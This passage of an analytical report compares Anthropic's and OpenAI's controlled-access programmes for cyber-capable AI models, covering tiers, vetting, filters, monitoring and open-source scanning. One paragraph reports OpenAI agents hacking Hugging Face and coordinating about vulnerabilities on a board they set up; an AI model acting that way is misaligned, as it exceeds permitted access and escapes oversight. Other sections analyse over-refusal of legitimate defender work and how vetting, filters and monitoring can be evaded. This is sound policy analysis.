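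The figure of 129,000 gives a good idea of how much work partners now had, but without the number of repairs it is a poor measure of how much safer they were. Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, told Todd that a large count of CVEs did not prove value either, because a flaw in an exposed critical system matters far more than one in a system that is effectively isolated.

### Was Mythos better than other models?

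Bruce Schneier had agreed with Mozilla that AI bug-finding favours defenders, but he did not trust Anthropic's May results. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the programme a "fantastic PR move" and said it was untrue that Mythos found vulnerabilities better than other models. He found it odd that so few of the flaws had patches, thought there was "something fishy about the data", and objected that Anthropic was asking people to take its word.

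Schneier cited no test to support his claim about other models. One reader replied that Schneier could not know this either without the data Anthropic was withholding.

Anthropic had already conceded part of the point in its May update, acknowledging that many publicly available models could find large numbers of vulnerabilities. It still saw Mythos Preview as ahead in finding the most sophisticated flaws and in exploiting them, a much more modest claim than "far ahead of any other AI model".

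The evidence on exploitation favours Anthropic. Mythos Preview came first on ExploitGym, though GPT-5.5 was not far behind, and led ExploitBench by a wide margin. XBOW, an independent security company, called it a significant step up over every existing model on XBOW's own test of web exploits. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, also concluded that independent evaluations pointed to significant advances.

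Schneier was writing about finding flaws, however, and in those two benchmarks the model is told about a flaw at the start. Mozilla's experience is more relevant. It found more than ten times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as it had in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. The later search was harder in one way, because Mozilla had already removed the flaws that Opus found. But Anthropic's account does not include how much computing or staff time went into each search, and Mozilla's engineers had presumably learned from their first attempt. Some of the increase could come from searching harder. The comparison also leaves out other companies' models.

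A fairer comparison would give several models the same budget and the same code, with no flaws marked, and count their false alarms as well as their real findings. Showing a cheaper model the faulty function and asking what is wrong with it would not be enough, because most of the work in a real search is deciding which of many thousands of functions deserve attention.

Schneier's flat denial therefore goes beyond his evidence, while Anthropic's public results do not show how much better Mythos Preview was at finding ordinary flaws. The size of that advantage affects the case for Glasswing. If public models could find most of the same vulnerabilities, defenders outside the programme had less reason to wait for an invitation, and withholding Mythos Preview kept less from attackers. Anthropic's own figures partly support the view that public models could do this. In three weeks, customers of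 Claude Security, its code-scanning product, used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

The missing patches he complained about have a simpler explanation, which is that many of the reports were recent and some open-source maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. The low figure in the May update was for open-source projects, where maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Mozilla, which had paid engineers and control of its own code, fixed all 271 flaws. The newsletter Resilient Cyber said the update confirmed its argument of almost a year that finding flaws was becoming nearly free while fixing them still depended on people.

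The complaint that nobody can check the data is harder to answer. Anthropic withholds details so that attackers cannot use them. That is a good reason to keep an unpatched flaw secret, but a much weaker one for withholding how many flaws each partner found and what share it has patched, because an attacker could not learn where to look from either number. Partners may have commercial reasons to keep these figures private, but those reasons don't serve public safety.

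### Protecting large companies first

Most of the launch partners were already among the organisations best able to protect themselves. IAPS described the programme as limiting Mythos to "a few major technology companies". That description leaves out the 40 or so other organisations but fits most of the partners Anthropic named. A regional hospital or a small water company, with few security staff and old equipment, received nothing directly in April.

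Anthropic replies that its partners' software runs nearly everywhere, so repairing it reduces the risk for billions of people. This argument is reasonable for an operating system or a browser. It applies less to a hospital whose weak point is a specialist product from a company outside the programme, or its own badly configured server.

Even where the argument holds, customers who update slowly may be worse off for a while, because each new patch can show attackers the flaw it fixes. Anthropic acknowledged this danger in May, describing a risky interim period in which vulnerabilities are found quickly but patched slowly. It advised organisations to test and install patches faster, and to use protections that help even when a patch is late, such as multi-factor authentication and thorough logging.

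There were also practical reasons to begin with a small group. Each new member adds a place where someone could steal access to the model or misuse it, and large companies are easier to vet and usually better at guarding their accounts. The June expansion brought in utilities and healthcare organisations, but the project still had only about 200 members, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

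Glasswing was also good publicity for Anthropic, as Schneier noted. The June expansion came one day after the company filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, according to HaystackID, a legal data company. The timing is a reason to read Anthropic's totals carefully, but it has no bearing on whether the flaws were real. Anthropic also gave up sales to everyone outside the programme by holding back its most capable model.

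In October Anthropic stopped running Glasswing as a separate programme. Existing members moved into the least restricted of three new access tiers, and many more defenders could apply for the other two (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Two days after announcing this change, Anthropic (2026) launched a further effort to protect critical infrastructure and open-source software. It wrote that Glasswing's partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities, "but we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

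## OpenAI's action plan for wider access

On 29 April 2026, three weeks after Anthropic launched Glasswing, OpenAI published *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), a plan for getting strong cyber models to many more defenders. The plan does not mention Anthropic, but it argues against limiting such models to "a very small number of approved partners", which was a fair description of Glasswing at the time.

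### Why OpenAI wanted wider access

OpenAI thinks models that are good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities will spread well beyond a few American companies and almost certainly become available worldwide, because techniques spread, competitors catch up and open-source models improve. It argues that democratic countries therefore have a temporary lead and can still decide how to use it.

Attackers are also already using AI to write phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files, and to scout targets, write malicious software and avoid detection. OpenAI says mid-range models are good enough to help with this, and the systems under attack are often old or irregularly patched. Holding back the best models does little to stop these attackers, but it leaves most defenders without help. Government agencies, banks, utilities, software makers and local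 councils all have systems to protect, and a few dozen partners cannot do that work for them.

Anthropic had made much the same prediction, that the abilities would spread, when it launched Glasswing. OpenAI's point about mid-range models is weaker. If those models help attackers with phishing and scouting, defenders can use them too, and nobody was withholding them. ExploitBench showed that the strongest models add most in writing exploits. Giving more people that ability helps only if OpenAI can tell defenders from attackers fairly reliably, and the plan contains no estimate of how often the company would get this wrong.

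OpenAI calls its approach "controlled acceleration". The company would give trusted defenders strong models quickly, while keeping the ability to monitor their use and step in. Users must accept more vetting, account security and monitoring for models that can do more or refuse less.

### The five pillars

OpenAI divides the plan into five pillars. Some describe work already under way, while others mostly describe what OpenAI hopes to see.

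The first, "democratizing cyber defense", relies on Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives vetted users models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI said it would expand the programme within days. It promised government bodies at every level a way to join, and priority for companies whose work protects thousands or millions of others, starting with finance. It said only that it "intended" to reach smaller hospitals, school districts and water utilities through security companies and other intermediaries. It also intended to extend access to allied countries, but gave no date or number of places.

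OpenAI has since agreed to approve every verified federal, state, local and tribal government body in the United States for its broader level of access, at half the usual price. The agreement runs from October 2026 to the end of 2028.

The second pillar, coordination between government and industry, consisted almost entirely of proposals. OpenAI wanted a shared view of the threat, faster exchange of information about attackers, and more sharing between AI companies through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. It also suggested that the government lead a real-time coordination hub, but named no agency that had agreed to run one. OpenAI discussed the government's role again in a blueprint that October.

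For the third pillar, OpenAI described how it was protecting its own models from theft, leaks, disloyal employees and rivals who might copy a model by training on its answers. It was tightening access controls, separating sensitive systems and bringing in outside testers, and it had already announced a wider security partnership with Microsoft. OpenAI set no standard that outsiders could use to check how well its models were protected.

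The third pillar also missed the danger that a model might break into something without anyone telling it to, which became obvious within months. In August OpenAI was investigating how its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that, according to two employees, the agents had set up a message board and left each other notes about vulnerabilities they found. OpenAI has since acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from both misuse and misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

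The fourth pillar, "visibility and control", is the most practical. Everyone gets default filters, and approved users also accept identity checks, legal declarations and monitoring. OpenAI reviews activity after the fact against what it knows about attackers. If the danger grows, it can block more requests, cut quotas, make people log in again, move them to a lower access tier or end their access.

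The last pillar is about ordinary people, who already send ChatGPT more than 15 million messages a month asking whether something is a scam. That figure indicates demand for this help but doesn't measure how often the answers are right. OpenAI's main new promise here was to improve the security of ChatGPT accounts within days. It was probably referring to Advanced Account Security, a setting OpenAI soon made compulsory for some of its cyber users.

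### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex and almost three months before the plan came out. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that filters that looked only at the request had hindered legitimate work. The company therefore began to also consider who was making the request.

To get access, individuals could verify their identity on a web page, and companies could ask their OpenAI representative to cover a whole team. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only programme. The developer Willison (2026) noted that the identity check used a photo of a government-issued document, which a company called Persona processed. Approved users still could not use the models to steal data, create or spread malware, or test systems without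 permission. OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

A passport photo shows who someone is but gives little indication of what they plan to do. It probably helps mainly by letting OpenAI connect suspicious requests to a real person and by making it harder for someone it bans to come back under another name. It does little against a thief who takes over an approved account, so OpenAI later added stricter sign-in rules.

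OpenAI at first wanted "very few users" to need to join the programme while it adjusted its filters, according to its *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers written during the pilot. By 14 April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says the company does not want to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves" and will instead rely on clear, objective criteria and automate the checks over time.

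The same announcement introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security tasks. It could also reverse engineer compiled programs, working out what they do without the source code. Only the highest tiers could use it, starting with vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. OpenAI warned that it might not offer these users zero data retention, under which it keeps no record of a customer's requests. It had similar doubts about access through other companies' platforms, where it might know less about who was using the model and why. But in August it began offering its cyber models through Amazon's cloud service, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026).

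Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) quotes Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, telling reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first 17 organisations to sign up for a rollout that the company had said would be gradual. Eight were large banks or investment firms, including Goldman Sachs and BlackRock, and most of the others were security or technology companies. The list looked a lot like Anthropic's, and five of the organisations were also launch partners in Glasswing. The credits went to smaller specialists, such as the security firms Trail of Bits and Semgrep.

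### How much the specialised models unlock

GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May, as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI meant it to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how refusals depend on a user's access, using a serious, already published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. With ordinary access, GPT-5.5 would not write an exploit for the flaw, but for a user with Trusted Access it built a vulnerable test server and a program that broke into it.

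OpenAI then asked for the exploit to be run against a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined and offered safer checks, while GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the attack and tried it on a local test machine. The published request does not identify the website's owner, and the model had no obvious way to find out. Protection at this level of access therefore comes mostly from vetting users beforehand and monitoring what they do.

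An update in June was also more capable, scoring 85.6% on CyberGym against 81.8% for GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

Security researchers complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing their requests. OpenAI tested this with requests for advanced work, such as getting round a login or linking several exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% of them and its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95%. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its usual filters and 2% without them.

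Removing the filters made almost no difference on these requests because the model had also learned to refuse them. A user who needs to prove that a complicated attack works therefore gets little from the broader level of access. The filters may still affect routine work such as reviewing code, which the test left out.

A completion rate also counts an answer whether or not the person asking had a right to it. One of OpenAI's examples of an improvement involved a request for a Mac tool that bypasses the system's password store and decrypts the browser's cookies. People hired to imitate attackers use such tools, but a thief can also use stolen cookies to get into someone's accounts. In May, OpenAI had listed credential theft among the things its safeguards would still block.

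GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses fewer requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not do better on every test. It beat Sol at turning known flaws into exploits on ExploitGym, but did worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributed the lower score to shorter, less detailed reports. On ExploitBench, Sol did best under the standard limit. OpenAI also used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that could be combined to escape its sandbox, and Google fixed the one that OpenAI described in detail. OpenAI reported more than 400 other flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an attacker extra privileges. Outsiders could not yet check these because OpenAI was still working with others to disclose and repair them.

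### Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI launched Daybreak on 11 May. Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) describes it as initially a set of products for finding and fixing flaws in software as developers write it. On 10 August, OpenAI added Trusted Access to Daybreak, with two levels. Blue gives approved users general models with fewer restrictions, and Red adds the specialised cyber models.

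The rules have changed with each new model. In November 2026 they were as follows, according to OpenAI's help pages.

| Level | Who can apply | Models that refuse less | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | None | Reviewing and patching code |
| Blue | Individuals and organisations | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Sorting reported flaws, analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins |
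| Red | Businesses only | The Blue models, newer ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval | Penetration tests, developing exploits, advanced research |

Individuals must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and turn on Advanced Account Security. They also need a physical security key, a small device that proves the owner is present at sign-in. A criminal who tricks the owner into revealing a password still cannot get in without the key. But anyone who loses all their keys and recovery codes may lose the account for good. OpenAI moved the deadline for existing users from 1 September to 1 October.

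Approved users still have to enable Daybreak in their settings or for a particular request, and organisations can limit it to certain staff or projects. Users may test a client's system with the client's explicit permission, but may not resell their access or build it into a product for customers. OpenAI warns developers that it may temporarily cut off access to a model if suspicious activity passes a set threshold.

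As the table shows, users at Blue, the broadest access level, get fewer refusals only on older models. They can run GPT-6.2 Astra, but with the same restrictions as everyone else. Getting fewer refusals on the newest models requires Red access, which individuals cannot apply for. In August, OpenAI described both levels as open to approved individuals, but by November it listed individual access to Red only as an exception.

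OpenAI had a strong reason to be careful with Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cyber capability. On 1 September it said that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced cyber features, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It says it is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue users. The restriction also follows from controlled acceleration, which requires more vetting as models improve. But wide access will usually be to older models unless OpenAI's ability to vet large numbers of people improves as fast as its ability to build models.

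### The withdrawals of August 2026

On about 19 August, nine days after OpenAI launched Blue and Red, individual users began losing access to Daybreak Blue without warning. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one user wrote that they had passed the checks on 11 August and had been using the model normally. Another had lost access after a single day. The verification page now looked as though they had never applied.

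A reply in the thread, written in the company's voice, blamed a technical issue that affected "a limited set of users" and told them to verify again. Several users tried again and failed. The most detailed complaint, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), came from someone who had had access for more than a month. Support staff confirmed that a fault on OpenAI's side had caused the loss and told the user to reapply. The system then judged the user ineligible, and support said it could neither restore the earlier approval nor change the new result.

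OpenAI wrote on its help page that it had "corrected a technical issue in our verification process and removed access" from the affected accounts. It admitted that the error was its own and apologised. It said it would judge new applications under its current requirements and did not guarantee approval. It also wrote there that users could not appeal against a failed verification and that support could not overrule one.

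The users assumed that a fault had wiped out valid approvals. OpenAI may instead have deliberately removed people whom the faulty check should have rejected, which would fit its wording at least as well. That would explain why some failed the second time, but not why, according to one user, the system rejected people even after Persona had confirmed their identity. OpenAI did not say how many people lost access, how many regained it or what the original check had missed. It is also unclear from the posts how many of the users were professional security researchers.

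OpenAI did not accuse these users of misuse. Its April plan had described removing access where it detected abuse and adjusting safeguards in proportion to the evidence. In August it removed people because of its own mistake and gave them no way to challenge the result. OpenAI has a security reason to be strict, since an impostor could try to talk a support agent into overruling a failed check. But it could still let a separate team, rather than every support agent, review the cases of people it had already approved.

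Smaller problems had similar results. OpenAI withdraws individual approval if a user turns off the required security settings, no longer has a qualifying key or leaves an eligible plan. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user who had let a paid plan lapse described renewing it as instructed, then repeatedly failing verification with documents that had worked before. These are unconfirmed accounts from people with a grievance, and users who had no trouble had little reason to post. But all of the accounts come from individuals, who go through an automated check, while organisations usually have an OpenAI account team they can call when something goes wrong.

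### What "democratizing" has meant

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that by early September thousands of people at about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak. It also announces a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access and support. OpenAI had referred to hundreds of teams in April, so direct access had grown quickly. The total does not separate Blue from Red, and one organisation might have several workspaces. It is good evidence that the programme reached well beyond a few dozen large companies, but it gives little indication of how many defenders could use the strongest models without the usual refusals.

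Many more organisations are likely to encounter these models through a security company. In August OpenAI expanded a partner programme that included consultancies such as Accenture and KPMG and security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says that partners do not pass their access on to customers. Partners agree the limits of the work, run the model and review what it finds. By September more than 35 products and services from such companies used Daybreak models.

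This arrangement may suit a small water company better than having its own account. The company probably has nobody who could judge a model's findings, and OpenAI had recognised in April that smaller providers often could not run these models themselves. But the customer depends on what the security company chooses to offer and what it charges. OpenAI chooses the companies that sell to small defenders, rather than choosing among thousands of defenders itself.

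Other people benefit without having access or buying anything. Chrome's users are safer once their browsers install Google's repair to V8. OpenAI also argued in May that companies such as Cloudflare can block a likely attack on the network while their customers are still installing a patch. This would give the hospital in the earlier example some protection during its long wait.

This arrangement suits independent researchers least. They often find flaws in other people's products, and may need to prove that a flaw is exploitable to convince a sceptical software maker. OpenAI reserves the models that are best at this work for Red, and a security company's service doesn't replace them for researchers who search for flaws themselves. Unless OpenAI makes an exception, these researchers have to join an approved business or rely on models that refuse most of their requests.

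## Anthropic's access tiers and how they are enforced

Anthropic also reserves its most permissive access for organisations, so independent researchers face a similar limit there. But since October 2026, anyone accepted into its Cyber Verification Program can use its newest models, and their access tier determines how much of their security work the filters block.

According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the publicly available Claude Fable 5.2 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards, mainly for cyber security and biology. Vetted defenders with access to Mythos therefore benefit mainly from its looser restrictions.

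### What the public models block

Anthropic calls the safeguards on its public models conservative and says they block most cyber work. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page revised since October, lists some everyday tasks that remain open to everyone: reviewing code, finding vulnerabilities in one's own source code, patching known problems and sorting security alerts. The filters may interrupt people who analyse malicious software or check whether an exploit works. The two volunteers in the earlier example could ask a public model to look for the missing length check and write the patch, but a filter might stop it from showing how an attacker would use the flaw.

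Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back for lack of such safeguards, and on 2 June 2026 it still called making them "both strong and precise enough" a major challenge. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It seems to have managed this by giving up some precision, since Fable 5 blocked dual-use cyber work in general, including much that defenders do. The system could pass a blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user could still get an answer in some cases.

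### The three tiers

The program began in April with a single level of access, which covered only Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. The October version has three tiers, all of which include Mythos. The table follows the current version of Anthropic's help page.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it permits | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, sorting and confirming reported flaws | No default limit | Two days |
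| Red Team | Organisations only | Authorised penetration tests, developing exploits and attack tools | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks | Up to 25 | None |

Anthropic says most operators of critical infrastructure need only Defense Access. A regional hospital or a town's water company can apply. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details and confirm they use multi-factor authentication.

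The new tiers may allow some independent researchers to do less than the old program did. In September, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email that its recipient posted online, listed basic penetration testing among the activities the company would no longer block by default. Penetration testing now belongs to the Red Team tier, which individuals cannot join. However, individuals get a stronger model under the new tiers, and existing members keep their old terms on the models they already use.

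Red Team applicants have to show that attacking systems is their job. A company's own team must provide evidence of an established security programme and of its testers' skills, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. A security firm can offer a recognised accreditation, membership of an international body for incident responders, or a recent CVE credited to it. Smaller firms without any of these can submit testers' certificates and an edited client report instead.

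The CVE option may become a weaker test of skill as models make flaws easier to find. But a CVE still shows that the firm reported a flaw openly, which a criminal group would have less reason to do.

Anthropic's decisions about which applicants to approve also have commercial effects. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued in June that selective access was creating a new centre of power, because AI companies help decide which defenders can use the most advanced capabilities. A testing firm that waits months for approval may lose work to a rival that already has it. Anthropic also sells its own code-scanning product, so some applicants may be its competitors. Published criteria reduce this problem, but Anthropic still decides who meets them.

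### The American government's part

Anthropic reviews every applicant for the Specialized tier in depth, together with the US government. An applicant must show that it has authority to test these systems and must explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic's help page doesn't make clear what the government checks or whether it can veto an application.

Project Glasswing's members did not need new approval for current models. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad. A foreign grid operator that wants the most permissive access therefore depends partly on American officials.

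Anthropic also considers where an applicant operates, including the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over its access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, since they might use the same capabilities for other purposes. These concerns are reasonable, but they mean equally skilled defenders may get different answers because of their country or clients.

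### What the filters stop at each tier

Anthropic tested the boundaries between the tiers with CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated multi-stage attacks. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* presents the benchmark as a response to older tests, which set isolated tasks and miss the uncertainty and interdependent steps of a real campaign.

Todd reports that the public model's filters blocked the first prompt every time. With Defense Access, the filters blocked 46 of 50 attempts. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50. This was the same success rate as with no safeguards, so the other 16 attempts failed because of the model's limits.

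The Defense result is good but leaves some room for misuse. If the four attempts that got past the filters succeeded as often as the unrestricted model did, about three of the 50 attacks would have worked, compared with 34 at the next tier. An attacker could also keep trying. At an 8% chance per attempt, ten independent attempts would give a 57% chance of getting past the filters at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that blocks one request will probably block a similar one. A long run of blocked attacks should also attract attention, but only if someone is monitoring the account.

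Even for users with Red Team Access, Anthropic says it blocks actions in real time if they could cause physical harm or mass disruption, such as deploying ransomware. Its rules for every tier also prohibit extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a service with traffic) and any request with a stated malicious purpose, though few criminals will state one. However, a ransomware attack starts much like a penetration test, so a criminal with Red Team Access could use the model for the early steps and then install ransomware obtained elsewhere.

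Above the Defense tier, protection against an ordinary break-in comes mainly from vetting users, monitoring them and withdrawing access. This is hard to avoid, because a filter that blocked realistic attacks would also block the tests these customers are paid to carry out.

### Refusing defenders and missing attackers

A stricter filter can refuse more of defenders' legitimate requests. Suppose a public model receives 10,000 security requests, of which 100 (1%) are malicious. A filter that wrongly refuses 5% of legitimate requests and misses 10% of malicious ones would refuse 495 of the 9,900 legitimate requests and let 10 malicious ones through.

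This filter classifies most requests correctly, but 495 of its 585 refusals (85%) affect defenders, because defenders send 99 requests for every one from an attacker. The table compares this filter with a stricter one and a looser one, using invented error rates.

| Filter | Legitimate requests wrongly refused | Malicious requests missed | Defenders' requests refused | Attackers' requests let through |
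|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20% | 2% | 1,980 | 2 |
| Middle | 5% | 10% | 495 | 10 |
| Loose | 1% | 40% | 99 | 40 |

Going from the middle filter to the strict one stops eight more malicious requests and refuses 1,485 more legitimate ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each malicious request could do, so a developer might choose a stricter filter for a more capable model. Even with the middle filter, a defender who makes 40 requests a day would have an 87% chance of at least one wrongful refusal on any given day, if the mistakes were independent.

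Vetting users can reduce the share of requests that are malicious. If it lowered that share from 1% to 0.1%, 10 in every 10,000 requests would be malicious. With no filter, all 10 would get through, as many as with the middle filter and no vetting, but the model would refuse no legitimate requests.

Those 10 could do more damage, though, because an attack usually takes many requests. A filter that stops most of them may break up the attack, while an approved attacker could get help with every step. Vetting also turns away honest people who lack the right documents. They don't appear in a count of refused requests because they never get to send any.

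### How often models refuse legitimate work

There is little evidence on refusals in practice. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports Anthropic's figure that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. That figure counts justified blocks as well as wrongful ones, and it includes requests about biology and chemistry. Most people who use the model are also not doing security work. If one session in 20 involved security, biology or chemistry and the safeguards triggered in 4% of all sessions, they would be interrupting four in five of the sessions on those subjects.

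In an account published by AppSec Santa (2026), a researcher describes being blocked one morning while analysing malicious software and approved for the program that afternoon. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a post by another practitioner, describes a harmless question to Claude Code being blocked in April. After approval, the model answered a request that the practitioner expected it to refuse. So the filters made mistakes in both directions, but two accounts from the spring are too few to show how often, and Anthropic has changed its models and filters since.

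Anthropic warns approved users that its systems may still refuse or block permitted work. The company could measure this problem better than outsiders can. After approving a user, it could count how many of the user's requests that the public filters had blocked are allowed under the new tier. This would show how much the default filters hinder real defenders, though only those who applied and were approved.

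### Monitoring and its cost in privacy

Some misuse is visible only across many requests, as when the group that used Claude Code for espionage split up its work. Anthropic therefore keeps prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models, including Fable, for at least 30 days. In the Cyber Verification Program, it requires data retention for the Opus and Sonnet models too.

By default, Anthropic's staff can't read these records. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a flag or a legal duty requires keeping it longer. An intruder could spread an operation over several months, so the data on its early steps might be deleted before anything looked suspicious.

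The records are unusually sensitive for a security team because they may include unpatched flaws, network diagrams, and clients' data that the team has no right to share. Anyone who stole them would learn where to attack. Banks and hospitals may also face legal limits on who can see their information. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes objections from business customers, including concerns about European data-protection law.

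Anthropic designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a customer can keep the records of its conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search recent activity for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks, and send any warnings to the customer. No Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the system entered public beta in late November.

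This arrangement should work well when an outsider steals a customer's account or one employee misuses it, because the customer wants to find the culprit. It is weaker when the customer is dishonest, since the people who read the warnings may be the ones who caused them. Anthropic's automated systems would still detect the pattern, but without the usual human check. Anthropic then has to rely more on vetting, especially for Red Team customers, whose attacks the filters mostly allow.

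Until the system is generally available, some organisations have an exemption that lets them use the program for their own security work with no data retention, so Anthropic has no stored conversations to search for patterns. The filters still check requests as they arrive, but in the CyScenarioBench test they blocked nothing at the Red Team tier. The exemption may be reasonable for a large bank with its own monitoring, but it removes one of the main protections at the tiers that depend on that protection most.

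### Stolen accounts and withdrawn access

A thief can get round Anthropic's vetting, as with OpenAI's, by taking over an approved account. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes secure sign-in methods, calls this the most obvious way into such a programme in *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*. Anthropic says that some recent attempts to misuse AI models involved stolen or misappropriated credentials from business customers. It gave no numbers and did not link the thefts to the Cyber Verification Program, so it is unclear how often this happens to vetted defenders.

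Anthropic has tightened its sign-in rules. Defense customers must replace their API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. This limits how long a stolen key works, but a week is plenty of time for an AI agent, since GPT-6.2 Astra typically finished AISI's hardest test in under a day. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys at this tier and require phishing-resistant sign-in methods.

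Red Team customers must already use such methods, along with company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network connections and background checks on staff. Anthropic can enforce some of these rules itself, and its developer console keeps a workspace inactive until the key settings are right. For others, such as background checks, it relies on the organisation's own statement that it complies.

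If Anthropic sees activity that breaks its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. Withdrawing access stops further use of the model, but the user keeps any exploit they have already obtained, so it limits the damage only if monitoring catches the misuse early.

### Giving defenders results without the model

Another way to reduce the risk is to have fewer people prompt the model directly. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argued that direct access is the riskiest kind, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Someone who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less control over the model.

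Anthropic began running Mythos 5 inside its code scanner, Claude Security. A customer chooses which of its own code to scan and receives a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but cannot ask Mythos to write an exploit. A person must approve each patch.

Security companies can build similar services, but even program members need Anthropic's separate approval for each service they offer clients. Under the staff-run option, the security company's employees must operate the model and review the results before the client sees them. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw answers. It does not yet approve products that let customers write their own prompts.

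The results need protection too, because an attacker could use a list of unpatched flaws to find where to attack. Having a copy of a company's private code is at least some evidence of a right to scan it, but anyone can copy volunteers' open-source library and present it as their own.

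## Scanning open-source software, where many flaws are found and few are fixed

Anthropic can avoid the problem of impostors by scanning open-source code itself and sending the results only to the maintainers. By May 2026 it had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects that much of the internet depends on.

One of them was wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices. Among other things, it checks the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built an exploit that could forge these certificates, making an attacker's copy of a bank's site look genuine. The wolfSSL maintainers patched the flaw. As far as outsiders can tell, most of the other findings remain unpatched, though the exact number is unclear from the published figures.

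### The May figures, stage by stage

The May update on Glasswing contained the first full set of numbers for these scans. Each figure is part of the one before it, but only down to the fifth row.

| Stage | Number | Part of which group |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings of any severity | 23,019 | Everything the model reported |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 | The 23,019 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | The 6,202 |
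| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | The 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | The 1,587 |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 | A separate group, some of it unchecked |
| Patched | 75 | The 530 |

Nothing is lost between the first two rows. The model simply rated the other 16,817 candidates as medium or low.

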